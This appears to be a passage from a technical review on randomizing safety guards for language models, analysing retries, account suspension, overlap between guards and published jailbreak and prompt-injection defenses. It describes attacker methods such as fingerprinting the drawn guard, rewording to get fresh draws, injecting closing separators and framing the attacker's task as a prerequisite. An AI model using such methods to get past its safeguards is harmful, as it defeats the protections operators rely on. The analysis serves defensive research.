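The random search, called Square Attack, changes a square patch of the image and keeps the change if the score improves. Averaging helped it a lot within the same limit. The gradient-estimation attack gained much less, and on ImageNet with a fixed limit it did slightly worse because averaging left it fewer steps.

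Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect. They support this with a theorem that bounds the attacker's remaining error, and part of that bound doesn't vanish however many queries the attacker averages. But it is an upper bound, so the attacker's actual error could be smaller. In their own table, averaging helped random search considerably.

More recently, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that noise of this kind only delays attackers, who can always average over it or make more queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries per image, one version of Square Attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on 99% of images. Input noise reduced this to 81%, output noise to 64%, and multiplying the scores by a random number to 47%.

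Their own defense changes the returned scores without using randomness, pointing the attacker in a misleading direction while keeping the top label the same. It reduced the success rate to 31%. Because the error is the same every time, averaging can't remove it. In a test with two attacks adapted to such defenses, the more successful one beat it on 30% of ImageNet images, compared with 36% for random multiplication. The designers ran these tests themselves, and an attacker who learns how the scores are distorted might undo some of the distortion.

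A guard's operator can often hide the score, which is simpler than adding noise to it. Noise on a hidden score affects the attacker only if it sometimes changes the verdict, in which case it works exactly like a random threshold.

### Keeping the draw the same

An attacker who resends a text gets the same guard if the operator uses the sticky draws described in section 1, which depend on the account, the text or both. To tie the draw to the text, the operator computes it from the text and a secret key, so outsiders can't predict which guard will check a text.

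| What the draw depends on | How the attacker gets a new draw | What still works after one success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (new draw each time) | Resend the text | Nothing for certain, since the next try meets a new draw |
| The account | Open another account | The same text, every time on that account |
| The text | Change a few words | The same text, for anyone who copies it |
| The account and the text | Open another account or change a few words | The same text on the same account |

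When the draw is tied to the account, the retry formula still holds, but $n$ counts accounts instead of tries. If a text passes one guard in four, the attacker needs four accounts on average. If one configuration in a pool of 50 is weak, the average is 50 accounts. The amount of protection depends on how hard new accounts are to get.

An attacker who stays on one account has time to identify its guard (Section 1), and may need only a few questions. An attacker with copies of all eight guards in a pool can pick harmless but borderline questions that some of the guards block and others allow. If each question splits the remaining candidates in half, three questions are enough to identify the guard, and the attacker can then send a wording designed to beat it. If every guard has some wording that beats it, one account is enough. Drawing a new guard at random for every request prevents this,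 because knowing which guard handled the last request doesn't help predict the next one.

Tying the draw to the text has a different weakness. Changing a word, a space or a spelling produces a new draw, so $n$ becomes the number of rewordings an attacker tries, and a program can generate thousands. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* describes attackers who already work this way, sampling new prompts until one succeeds or they run out of attempts. An operator can ignore differences in spacing and capital letters when computing the draw, but recognizing every paraphrase of a request is about as hard as building a better guard. Because everyone who sends the same text gets the same guard, a jailbreak that works for its inventor also works for anyone who copies it exactly, which is one of the problems randomization was supposed to solve.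 Computing the draw from the account as well as the text fixes the copying problem.

### Suspending accounts after three blocks

If the operator suspends an account after its third block, each refusal brings the attacker closer to losing the account. With a fresh draw for each request, and a probability $p$ that a request passes, the account gets at least one answer before its third block with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. On average, it lasts $3/(1-p)$ requests and yields $3p/(1-p)$ answers.

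| Pass probability | Chance of an answer before suspension | Average number of accounts for one answer | Average number of answers per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% | 17 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1.0 | 27 |

Suspension and randomness work better together than either does alone. An attack that gets past a fixed guard is never blocked, so the account never reaches the suspension limit. A randomized guard will eventually block any text with a pass probability below 1 if the attacker keeps sending it. An attacker who uses a text that passes a quarter of the time to get answers to eight forbidden questions would be blocked 24 times on average and use up about nine accounts. With a pass probability of 0.9, the attacker would be blocked about once and need one account.

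Combining suspension with a draw tied to the account further increases the number of accounts an attacker needs, but only if the attacker has a single wording. At $p=0.02$, that attacker needs 50 accounts on average instead of 17, because a wording that fails once on an account will fail there again. If the attacker has three wordings that each get past a different configuration, trying all three on each account brings the average back down to about 17.

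The best study of how attackers respond to such penalties is about images. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that counting an attacker's total queries is misleading when the system punishes only those it flags. They describe the attacker's cost as

$$Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. They found that at least half of the queries made by existing attacks were flagged. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they guessed that one account can make at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones.

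One study redesigned existing attacks to approach the boundary from the permitted side in small steps, so that a search usually ends with its first flagged query. On a commercial detector of sexual images, the redesigned attack needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, while the original needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. Meta restricted accounts for a day after seven violations. Under a similar policy, the redesigned attack would use up 12 accounts and the original 25.

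That detector gave the same verdict each time, so the attacker could trust a query that passed. With random draws, a text that passes once may be blocked on the next try, and approaching the boundary gradually no longer keeps the number of blocks low. This probably makes a randomized guard harder to study, though Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test one. They also note that attackers can buy accounts, which limits what any suspension rule achieves.

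Suspension also affects harmless users. At a false positive rate of 1% per request, and if the errors are independent, about 8% of users would reach three blocks within 100 harmless requests and 58% within 300. At 0.05%, the refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its newer guard, only about one user in 2,000 would reach three blocks within 300 requests. In practice, the errors are concentrated among certain users, such as a nurse who often asks about overdoses. An operator would therefore need to count blocks over a short period or review accounts before closing them, and both let an attacker make more attempts.

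### Running every guard

Section 4 compared, for a single attempt, drawing a guard at random with running every guard and blocking the text if any of them flags it. Running them all blocks a text at least as often as the random draw does, and the gap widens when the attacker can retry. The table shows this for a harmful text that gets past some of three guards, each equally likely to be drawn.

| Guards that the text gets past | Draw one, 1 try | Draw one, 10 tries | Run all three, any number of tries |
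|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 33% | 98% | 0% |
| Two | 67% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Drawing one guard at random still blocks fewer harmless requests than running all three, and takes a third of the compute if the guards are similar. The three can run at the same time, though, so users wait only for the slowest. If each guard blocks 1% of harmless requests, a random draw also blocks 1%, while running all three blocks between 1% (if they all make the same mistakes) and 3% (if their mistakes never overlap). When only one guard misjudges a harmless question and blocks it, a retry with a fresh draw succeeds two times out of three, but the full set blocks the question every time unless the user rewords it.

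An operator who can't accept a false positive rate above 1% can raise the thresholds until each guard blocks about 0.33% of harmless requests, which keeps the total at or below 1%. Each guard then misses some harmful texts it used to catch. Whether the set still beats a single randomly drawn guard at 1% depends on how many harmful texts score between the old and new thresholds, which the operator has to measure on real attacks.

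As a compromise, the operator could also draw one guard for each request as usual but run all three on an account's next ten requests after any block. At a 1% false positive rate, about a tenth of harmless requests would go through all three guards. This would increase total compute by about a fifth, whereas running all three on every request would triple it. An attacker who resends a blocked text right away would face all three guards, but one who first sends ten harmless requests would get a new draw, so the operator would still need to count blocks over a longer period.

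## How different must the guards in a pool be?

A text that gets past every guard in a pool has a pass probability of 1, whatever odds the operator chooses and however often the draw changes. Attack C in the two-guard game of section 4 was a milder case of this problem. Randomness therefore can't reduce the attacker's success rate below the level that the guards' shared weaknesses allow.

### Measuring overlap

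The overlap of guard A with guard B is the chance that B misses a harmful request, given that A misses it. The overlap equals B's overall miss rate if the two guards' misses are unrelated, and 100% if B misses everything that A misses.

Suppose two guards each miss 20% of the wordings that an attacker might try, and the operator draws one of them with equal odds.

| | Low overlap (20%) | Medium overlap (60%) | Full overlap (100%) |
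|---|---|---|---|
| Wordings that pass both guards | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Wordings that pass only one | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Average pass rate on one random draw | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Wordings that pass sooner or later if the attacker resends them to fresh draws | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| Average number of wordings to try before finding one that passes both | 25 | 8 | 5 |

The average pass rate on one draw is the same in every column, so an operator who replays a fixed list of jailbreaks against a randomized guard and reports the average learns nothing about the weaknesses the guards share.

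Overlap between the guards matters when an attacker has copies of them and can test wordings privately. Against a single fixed guard, this attacker needs to try five wordings on average to find one that always works. With a pool, the average rises to 25 if overlap is low, but only to 8 if it is medium. An attacker who can't test privately but can resend the same text does better against guards that differ, because the text needs to pass only one of them.

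Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the guards miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same requests, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The medium column has $\rho=0.5$, which gives $0.04+0.5\times0.16=0.12$.

Overlap can be high just because one guard is weak. If A misses 5% of requests, B misses 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated, A's overlap with B is 50% and B's overlap with A is 5%. An operator should therefore compare each overlap with the second guard's miss rate.

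Overlap between pairs doesn't determine how well a larger pool will work, either. Suppose three guards each miss 20% of requests and every pair has an overlap of 50%. All three might miss the same 10% and each miss a further 10% alone. An attacker can then find a text that always passes. Or each pair might share a different 10%. Then no text passes all three guards, and the attacker's best text passes two times out of three.

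### Thresholds, prompts and models

A pool has the least variety when its guards are one model with different thresholds. The model ranks requests in the same order at every threshold, so the floor is the strictest threshold's miss rate, and an attacker has only one score to lower. Compared with always using the strictest threshold, drawing among several reduces false positives but does not block more harmful requests.

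Guards in a pool can share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of changing the prompt depends on the attack. It tested two versions of a guard called SelfDefend. The first version's prompt looks for harmful passages in the request, and the second's first summarizes what the user wants. The DrAttack attack breaks a harmful request into less suspicious pieces. Of 100 such requests, 59 got past the first version and 13 got past the second, so at most 13 of the 59 (22%) got past both.

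Harmful requests in Bengali produced a different result. The version that looks for harmful passages caught 25% of them and the summarizing version caught 42%, so at least a third got past both. The guard probably understood Bengali poorly, and neither prompt could make up for that.

Prompts can also differ mainly in quality. In *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates each request on a numerical scale, using graded examples in its prompt. Removing the examples raised the share of jailbreaks that passed from 2.5% to 70%. Adding the prompt without examples to a pool would help only if it caught requests that the better prompt missed.

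SelfGrader normally asks the model how malicious a request is and how benign it is, then averages the two scores. The results, averaged over six attacks, allow a comparison between this method and asking one of the questions, chosen at random.

| Question to the model | Jailbreaks that pass | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| How malicious? | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| How benign? | 48.5% | 0.2% |
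| One of the two, drawn with equal odds (calculated) | 24.8% | 14.7% |
| Both, with averaged scores | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Averaging was far better than a random draw would have been. The gap would probably shrink if each prompt had its own threshold, since one prompt was much stricter than the other.

Separate models offer the most room for variety, because they can differ in training data and architecture as well as instructions. But models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared general-purpose models on multiple-choice questions. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors. For a pool of guards, the relevant measure is the share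 of requests that both models get wrong. Whether their wrong answers match means little, because a guard can only be wrong about a harmful request by allowing it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a benchmark of legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6% of the questions. A pool of guards with that pattern would have a low floor despite its poor majority vote. But an attacker would search for inputs that defeat every guard, and nobody searched for such questions in this benchmark.

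### What researchers have measured on guards

Very little direct evidence exists. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that the literature recommends stacking safeguards but has not measured whether any pair of them fails on different inputs. Their study comes closest to measuring this directly, although only one of its seven safeguards is a language model trained as a guard. The others are two small classifiers that work on the main model's internal activity, a filter for improbable text, a check for unusual tokens, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that runs several scrambled copies of a request and takes a vote.

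The safeguards protected Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, against requests for 100 kinds of harmful content. For each harmful goal, an automated search designed with knowledge of the defense built a separate prompt against each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated every search three times and recorded which goals it reached. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like a large shared weakness.

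However, two runs of the same search with no guard had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of guards exceeded that by more than 0.026, which is well within the measurement's noise. Some harmful content was easy to get out of Vicuna and some was hard, regardless of the guard. Adjusting for this difficulty cut the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. A raw overlap figure can therefore make two guards look more alike than they are.

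Those correlations come from prompts written separately for each safeguard, so they are relevant to an attacker who knows which guard an account has drawn and can write a new prompt for it. An attacker who doesn't know the guard needs one prompt that passes several, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran all the safeguards on the same 800 finished prompts.

The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts. Four of the other safeguards blocked almost nothing and left the main model's answer unchanged for at least 770. Prompts made to attack the guard model got harmful answers past the other safeguards 55% to 78% of the time, while prompts made to attack the others got harmful answers past the guard model at most 2% of the time. Picking one of the seven safeguards at random with equal odds would have produced harmful answers to about 60% of the 800 prompts, compared with 1.4% for the guard model alone.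 The safeguards were different, but most of them were too weak to belong in a pool.

The guard model was less effective against an attack in which a second language model rewrote the request after seeing each reply. This attack succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original search, although it tried a median of 24 prompts per goal and the search tried 720. With no safeguard, the rewriting attack succeeded 22% of the time, so the guard model stopped very little of it. Any figure for overlap or transfer holds only for the attacks tested.

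Testing guards separately can also make a pool look safer than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of the safeguards together, leaving out the guard model, and succeeded on 57% of the goals. When they attacked the safeguards separately, every attack succeeded on only 47% of the goals. Part of the gap is probably luck, since a separate attack sometimes fails on a goal that it would reach on another try. The ARC attack in section 4 showed a similar gap with image classifiers.

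The study covers two small open models and doesn't test any pair of language-model guards. Its method also works poorly when defenses are good. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the search reached only about 15 of the 100 goals even with no safeguard in place, too few to estimate correlations reliably. If two guards each miss 3% of requests, an operator would need to test thousands of attacks to learn much about whether they miss the same ones.

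Published miss rates put a minimum on the share of requests that get past every guard in a pool, because guards that each catch few requests must miss many of the same ones. Wang and colleagues ran several guards on the same 600 requests from ActorAttack, which works toward a harmful goal over several messages. Llama Guard caught 3.3% of them, WildGuard 24.3%, and GuardReasoner, which reasons before its verdict, 26.0%. Even if no two of these guards caught the same request, together they caught only 53.6%, so at least 46.4% got past all three. Zhang and colleagues later reported lower catch rates for Llama Guard and WildGuard against the same attack, and their figures imply a minimum of 69%.

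These guards miss so many requests that the floor would be high even if their mistakes were unrelated. If three guards had the miss rates from Wang and colleagues and were independent, 54% of the requests would get past all three. Drawing one of the three with equal odds would let 82% through, while GuardReasoner alone let 74% through. But passing the guard doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, since the main model gave one to only 23% of these requests without a guard.

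The two papers report opposite results for Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier. ActorAttack requests got past it 99.5% of the time in the tests by Wang and colleagues and never in those by Zhang and colleagues. Adding it to the pool would leave the floor almost unchanged by Wang's figures and remove it by Zhang's. Operators can't choose a pool from published tables and need to test the candidates themselves on the same requests.

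### When coping with every draw removes the protection

Work on images suggests a deeper obstacle to making the guards in a pool differ. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) studied defenses that randomly transform an image before classifying it, such as the resizing and padding in section 3. They found that most had too little randomness to withstand even standard gradient attacks.

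They also found a trade-off between robustness and invariance, meaning that the classifier gives the same answer whichever transformation the defense draws. A useful classifier has to label ordinary images correctly under every transformation, so designers often train it on transformed images. The better it handles them, the less its answer depends on which transformation is drawn. In the extreme case, where the classifier $f$ gives $f(t_i(x))=f(x)$ for every image $x$ and every transformation $t_i$, an image that fools the classifier without any transformation fools it under all of them.

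The defenses in section 3 fit this pattern. The classifier behind random resizing and padding lost little accuracy on unaltered images, so it already worked with nearly every choice of size and padding, and one altered image could fool it under almost all of them. BaRT's much stronger transformations reduced accuracy more.

In slides on the work, Gao still says that randomness makes black-box attacks harder. Gao recommends separating robustness from invariance by forcing the attacker to solve several problems whose solutions don't transfer, for example with "orthogonal models" or different types of input. A pool of separately trained guards is an attempt to do this.

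Guards face a similar demand, because all of them must let harmless traffic through. If eight guards each have a false positive rate of 0.05%, at least 99.6% of harmless requests must pass all eight. In principle, the guards could still disagree about every harmful request. But if an attacker can make harmful requests look like harmless ones, the demand limits how different the guards can be.

Let $\alpha$ be the false positive rate of each of $N$ guards. Let $\delta$ measure how far the attacker's requests differ from harmless traffic. It is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the share of the attacker's requests that fall in the set and the share of harmless requests that do. Together the guards block at most $N\alpha$ of harmless traffic, so they block at most $N\alpha+\delta$ of the attacker's requests. The share that gets past every guard is therefore at least

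$$1-N\alpha-\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.3, at least 69.6% of the attacker's requests get past all eight guards, however differently the developers built them. If the attacker's requests look nothing like ordinary ones, $\delta$ is close to 1 and the formula gives no minimum, so it doesn't limit how much the guards can differ. Crude jailbreaks full of strange text fall into this case, which is easier for the defender. A request split into innocent-looking questions looks more like ordinary use, which may partly explain why so many ActorAttack requests passed all three guards.

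Loosening the demand costs money or loses users' goodwill. The safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested refused many of the same harmless requests. In a deliberately borderline set, 60% of requests were refused by at least one safeguard, compared with the 81% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. That overlap helps an operator who runs every guard, because it keeps down the total number of harmless requests refused. A guard that behaves differently from the rest is more likely to catch new attacks, but also to refuse harmless requests that the others allow.

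An operator can also try to increase $\delta$ by having guards screen the answer as well as the request, since the answer can contain evidence that a disguised request lacks. Against ActorAttack, Wang and colleagues found only a small benefit. Harmful answers got through 10.7% of the time when GuardReasoner screened both the request and the answer, and 14.3% when it screened the request alone. For WildGuard, the figures were 14.8% and 15.0%.

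## What have experiments on language models shown?

Since 2023, researchers have added randomness to many parts of systems built on language models, but rarely to the choice of guard. They have randomized which chatbot's answer a user sees, how a model picks its words, and how an application lays out its prompt, and they have made small random changes to the user's text. They have mostly tested these systems on attack prompts written in advance.

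A test of that kind can't show that randomness helps. Suppose configuration $i$ lets through a share $a_i$ of a fixed list of attack prompts, and the operator draws it with probability $w_i$. Apart from luck in the draws, the operator lets through

$$\sum_i w_i\,a_i\;\ge\;\min_i a_i.$$

On prewritten prompts, the expected attack success rate against a randomly drawn configuration is the average of the rates for the configurations in the pool, so at least one configuration would do as well as the random draw if the operator used it every time. Randomizing can help only when attackers adapt to whatever the operator is running, as in the two-guard game. If a randomized defense beats an undefended model on prewritten prompts, the improvement comes from the configurations in the pool rather than from the randomness.

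### Choosing among several chatbots' answers

*Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) was probably the first paper to test a defense for language models under the name "moving-target defense." Its system collects answers from several chatbots, filters out unsafe answers and refusals, and returns one of the rest. On eight chatbots, attack success fell from 37.5% to 0% and refusals from 50% to 0%.

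The random choice probably contributed little to this result. If three of eight chatbots give a harmful answer, picking one of the eight answers at random returns a harmful one 37.5% of the time, the same rate as before the draw. Random choice leaves the refusal rate unchanged too, so only the filter can bring either rate to zero.

The starting figures also suggest that the filter left few answers to draw from. On average, three of every eight answers would have been harmful and four would have been refusals, so the filter would have removed seven and left one, though the mix surely varied between queries.

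The filter is itself a fixed guard, and the result depends on it catching every harmful answer. Chen, Paliwal and Yan used existing jailbreaks, so their result of zero is weak evidence about an attacker who tries to get a harmful answer past the filter.

### Random decoding settings

Decoding settings control how a language model picks each next word. A higher temperature makes the words' probabilities more even, top-k limits the choice to the $k$ most likely words, and top-p limits it to the most likely words whose probabilities together reach $p$. Companies that rent a model from another developer can often change these settings and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) without access to the model's internals.

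In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) propose drawing the decoding settings and the system prompt at random for every request. Before deployment, they run the model on a benchmark of harmful requests under all 3,990 combinations of 19 temperatures, seven top-p values, six top-k values and five length limits. The results determine the odds of drawing each combination. ChatGPT rephrases the system prompt, and the operator keeps the versions that resist attacks best.

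Researchers tested the defense on five small open models against four attacks. GCG adds a string of odd characters found with gradients, AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutation, PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt, and DeepInception hides the request in layers of fiction. The attacker had no access to the target. The attack prompts came from an earlier defense paper and were mostly based on 50 harmful requests.

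The attacks succeeded 3% of the time or less on three of the five models without any defense, so a defense had almost no room to help. The results are clearest for Dolphin, a model released without the usual safety restrictions.

| Attack on Dolphin | No defense | Random settings | One fixed setting | FlexLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 56% | 66% | 64% | 32% |
| AutoDAN | 26% | 36% | 30% | 10% |
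| GCG | 38% | 48% | 52% | 16% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 46% | 56% | 0% |
| Average | 33% | 49% | 51% | 15% |

FlexLLM more than halved the average. But settings drawn at random did about as badly as one fixed setting, differing by only one request in 50 for PAIR, and both did worse than no defense. Randomness alone therefore explains none of the gain, which must come from how FlexLLM picks its settings or from the reworded system prompts. The comparison omits an obvious baseline, using the best setting and the best system prompt every time.

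Chen, Guo and Yan claim in their conclusion that the defense cut attack success from 74% to 0%. The 74% in their results is DeepInception's success rate against a rival defense, which splits words into smaller pieces. The same attack succeeded 10% of the time against Dolphin with no defense.

The way FlexLLM sets the odds is also puzzling. If a setting led the model to refuse $r$ harmful requests, the published algorithm gives it a weight of

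$$\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

A setting that refused 99 harmful requests gets a weight of 0.01, and one that refused none gets a weight of 1, so the operator draws the more compliant setting 100 times as often. A defense against jailbreaks needs the opposite, and elsewhere Chen, Guo and Yan describe the aim as refusing jailbreaks and treat a refusal as a sign that the attack failed. Either the printed algorithm has the weights reversed, or the gain came from the system prompts despite the weights.

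A second table covers "decoding-aware" attacks, which first search for the settings under which a model is weakest. For FlexLLM on Dolphin, it lists the same four success rates as the main table in the same order, 32%, 10%, 16% and 0%. But the attacks are in a different order, so 32% belongs to PAIR in one table and to DeepInception in the other. The figures are also identical with and without the search for weak settings. Chen, Guo and Yan interpret this as a sign of robustness, but copying a column from one table to the other would produce the same figures.

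Their one test of an attacker who adapts to the defense used GCG and AutoDAN on Llama 2. Both attacks failed every time, but they had also failed every time on undefended Llama 2.

Decoding-aware attacks also suggest a danger that the experiment didn't measure. If an attacker gains by trying many settings, an operator who draws new settings for each request lets the attacker try them just by resending a prompt. FlexLLM's weights never reach zero, so it sometimes uses even the weakest setting.

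### Random prompt structure

Other researchers have applied the idea to prompt injection. Many applications wrap outside text in separators, such as a pair of brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the separators can write the closing separator into the text, so that whatever follows looks like part of the application's prompt.

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that draws a different pair of separators for each request, a method called polymorphic prompt assembling. The researchers started with 100 handmade pairs, kept the 20 that worked best, and had a language model produce variations until they had 84 good ones. Each of the 84 let through at most 10% of a set of strong attacks, and the average was at most 5%.

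They then ran 1,200 attack prompts of 12 types against the defense, five times each. The attacks succeeded 8.17% of the time on Llama 3.3 and 4.28% on DeepSeek-V3, but just under 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacks were collected prompts and variants of them, so the averaging argument applies, and the best of the 84 pairs, used alone, would have done at least as well.

They also calculated what an attacker who knows the whole list of $n$ separators could achieve by guessing one:

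$$P_w=\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar P.$$

The first term is the chance of guessing right, and they assume that an attack always works after a right guess. In the second, $\bar P$ is the average chance that an attack works after a wrong guess. With 84 separators and $\bar P=5\%$, an attack has a 6.1% chance of success. Ten times as many separators would lower this only to 5.1%, and no number of separators would lower it below $\bar P$. Ten independent tries at 6.1% would succeed at least once 47% of the time.

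The formula treats $\bar P$ as a property of the separators, but $\bar P$ also depends on the attack. An attacker who knows the list would look for a wording that works whichever separators surround it, which is a form of expectation over transformation. Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

In their experiments, the wording of the system prompt affected attack success far more than the random draw did. They compared five ways of telling GPT-3.5 where the outside text begins and ends, using the same list of separators each time, and attack success ranged from 21% to 95%. Choosing among the five wordings at random with equal odds would have given about 47%, more than twice the rate from always using the best one.

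*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) retested the defense, which Liu helped invent. On Llama 3.3, an attack that splits its instructions into parts succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts. In the original study, attacks of that type had succeeded on the same model 1.6% of the time.

The two figures may not conflict. The original study tried about 100 attacks of each type five times, so 1.6% means eight successes in 500 attempts. One attack that works nearly every time would add only four or five successes to that total. The two studies also judged success differently, which may explain part of the gap. An attacker who finds such an attack will keep using it, so the 87% matters more to an operator than the 1.6% average.

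Dorzhiev and Liu worried mainly about leaks. If a model reveals a separator from a fixed list, the attacker can use it until the operator removes it. Their version therefore builds a new separator pair for each request, with 24 characters computed from the time, a session number and a random value.

| Attack and model | Separators drawn from a fixed list | New separators for each request |
|---|---|---|
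| Disguised spelling and urgency, Llama 3.3 | 88% | 38% |
| Instructions split into parts, Llama 3.3 | 87% | 13% |
| Disguised spelling and urgency, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |

The improvement on Llama 3.3 is large, while the one on DeepSeek is within the margin of error. But no separator leaked in any of these runs, so making leaks harmless can't explain the gain. The format of the new separators is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues found that long separators with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" resist attacks best, and every new separator has that form. The comparison doesn't include a fixed separator in the same format, which would have settled the question.

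New separators do help when the model leaks them. One attack got the model to reveal a separator from the fixed list 47% of the time but never got it to reveal a new one. Another asked the model to repeat its separators, which it always did, but a new separator is replaced by the next request, so the leaked one is useless. A guard's operator can't easily do the same, because nobody can produce a new and equally good guard for every request the way a program can produce 24 new characters in microseconds.

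### Adding noise and voting

Two other defenses borrow from randomized smoothing, the voting method for images. One, *SmoothLLM* (2023), makes several copies of a prompt and changes some characters at random in each. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the user receives one of the answers from the majority.

The design relies on the fragility of GCG's character strings, which attackers had fitted to the exact text that the model would see. Changing 10% of the characters, by inserting new ones or overwriting a short stretch, reduced the strings' success rate to below 1%. Randomly resizing images relied on the same kind of fragility, and that defense failed once attackers averaged over the resizing.

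An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM's voting could look for a string that still works after most of the changes, or write the jailbreak in ordinary sentences, which people and models can still read with a few typos. SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee covers only strings that stop working once some minimum number of characters changes, a condition set out in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025).

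*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) adds the noise one step later, to the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. The aim is to disrupt an attack while keeping more of the meaning. The model chooses each of the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer by a vote across ten noisy copies of the prompt, then writes the rest normally from the original prompt. The defense relies on the fact that a model usually keeps refusing once it has started to.

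Hase and colleagues tested their defense on two open models with ready-made jailbreaks from a public collection, 282 for Vicuna and 100 for Llama 2. They left out the GCG and PAIR prompts for Llama 2 because these worked only 3% and 0% of the time with no defense. They report that their defense balanced safety and usefulness better than SmoothLLM. Since the jailbreaks predate the defense, the result doesn't cover an attacker who designs a prompt to win the defense's vote on the first 20 tokens.

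Both defenses vote over many copies, so good results would mainly be evidence for the voting, as with image smoothing. Voting also doesn't solve the problem of repeated tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which studies attackers who send many random variations of a request, reports that SemanticSmooth, a defense of the same family, changed the success rate of a single try but made little difference over 100 tries.

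### Strong attacks on 12 defenses

The averaging argument doesn't apply to the study by Nasr and colleagues, because they built new attacks for each defense. They used four methods: following gradients, training a language model by rewarding it for successful prompts, using a language model to evolve a population of prompts, and holding a contest with more than 500 human participants. Both language-model methods repeatedly propose prompts, score them against the defended system and use the scores to propose better ones.

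| Type of defense | Defense | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or marks in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden information | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
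| | MELON | 76% without knowledge of the defense, 95% with it |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Spotlighting marks some of the text with special separators, so it closely resembles polymorphic prompt assembling with separators that don't change. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before the user's task. This attack doesn't depend on knowing any separator, so random separators would probably not stop it.

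None of the 12 defenses chooses randomly among guards. The two that rely on hidden information come closest, because an operator could change that information for every request.

Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text it is checking. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system flags the text as containing instructions that distracted the model. Nasr and colleagues wrote text that passed this check but redefined the user's task, and the system then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. Their attack didn't need the key, so a new key for every request wouldn't have helped.

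MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a hidden dummy request to summarize the same material. If the model takes the same actions both times, such as sending the same email, MELON treats the material as the source of the instructions. One attack on this defense succeeded 76% of the time. Attackers with full knowledge of the defense raised the rate to 95% by finding wordings that have no harmful effect when the model is summarizing. Drawing a different dummy request each time might defeat that trick and undo some of the increase. It might also disrupt the first attack, because that search ran against a single dummy request and could have adapted to it unintentionally. Nobody has reported testing this.

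The results for detectors are more discouraging for a pool of guards. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through several guardrails combined, and a random draw among the same guardrails wouldn't stop such attacks either. They explain that many of the successful texts look innocent out of context, so a detector couldn't block them without also blocking many harmless ones. In that situation, requiring every guard to pass ordinary traffic limits how much the guards can differ.

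A random draw would have added noise to the scores and verdicts that guided the automated search. People may be harder to disrupt, so a defense that slows the program will not necessarily slow them. On a selected set of defenses, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time, including with limited feedback. This comparison favors the humans, since it sets hundreds of people against one program.

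### What a random draw among guards would have done

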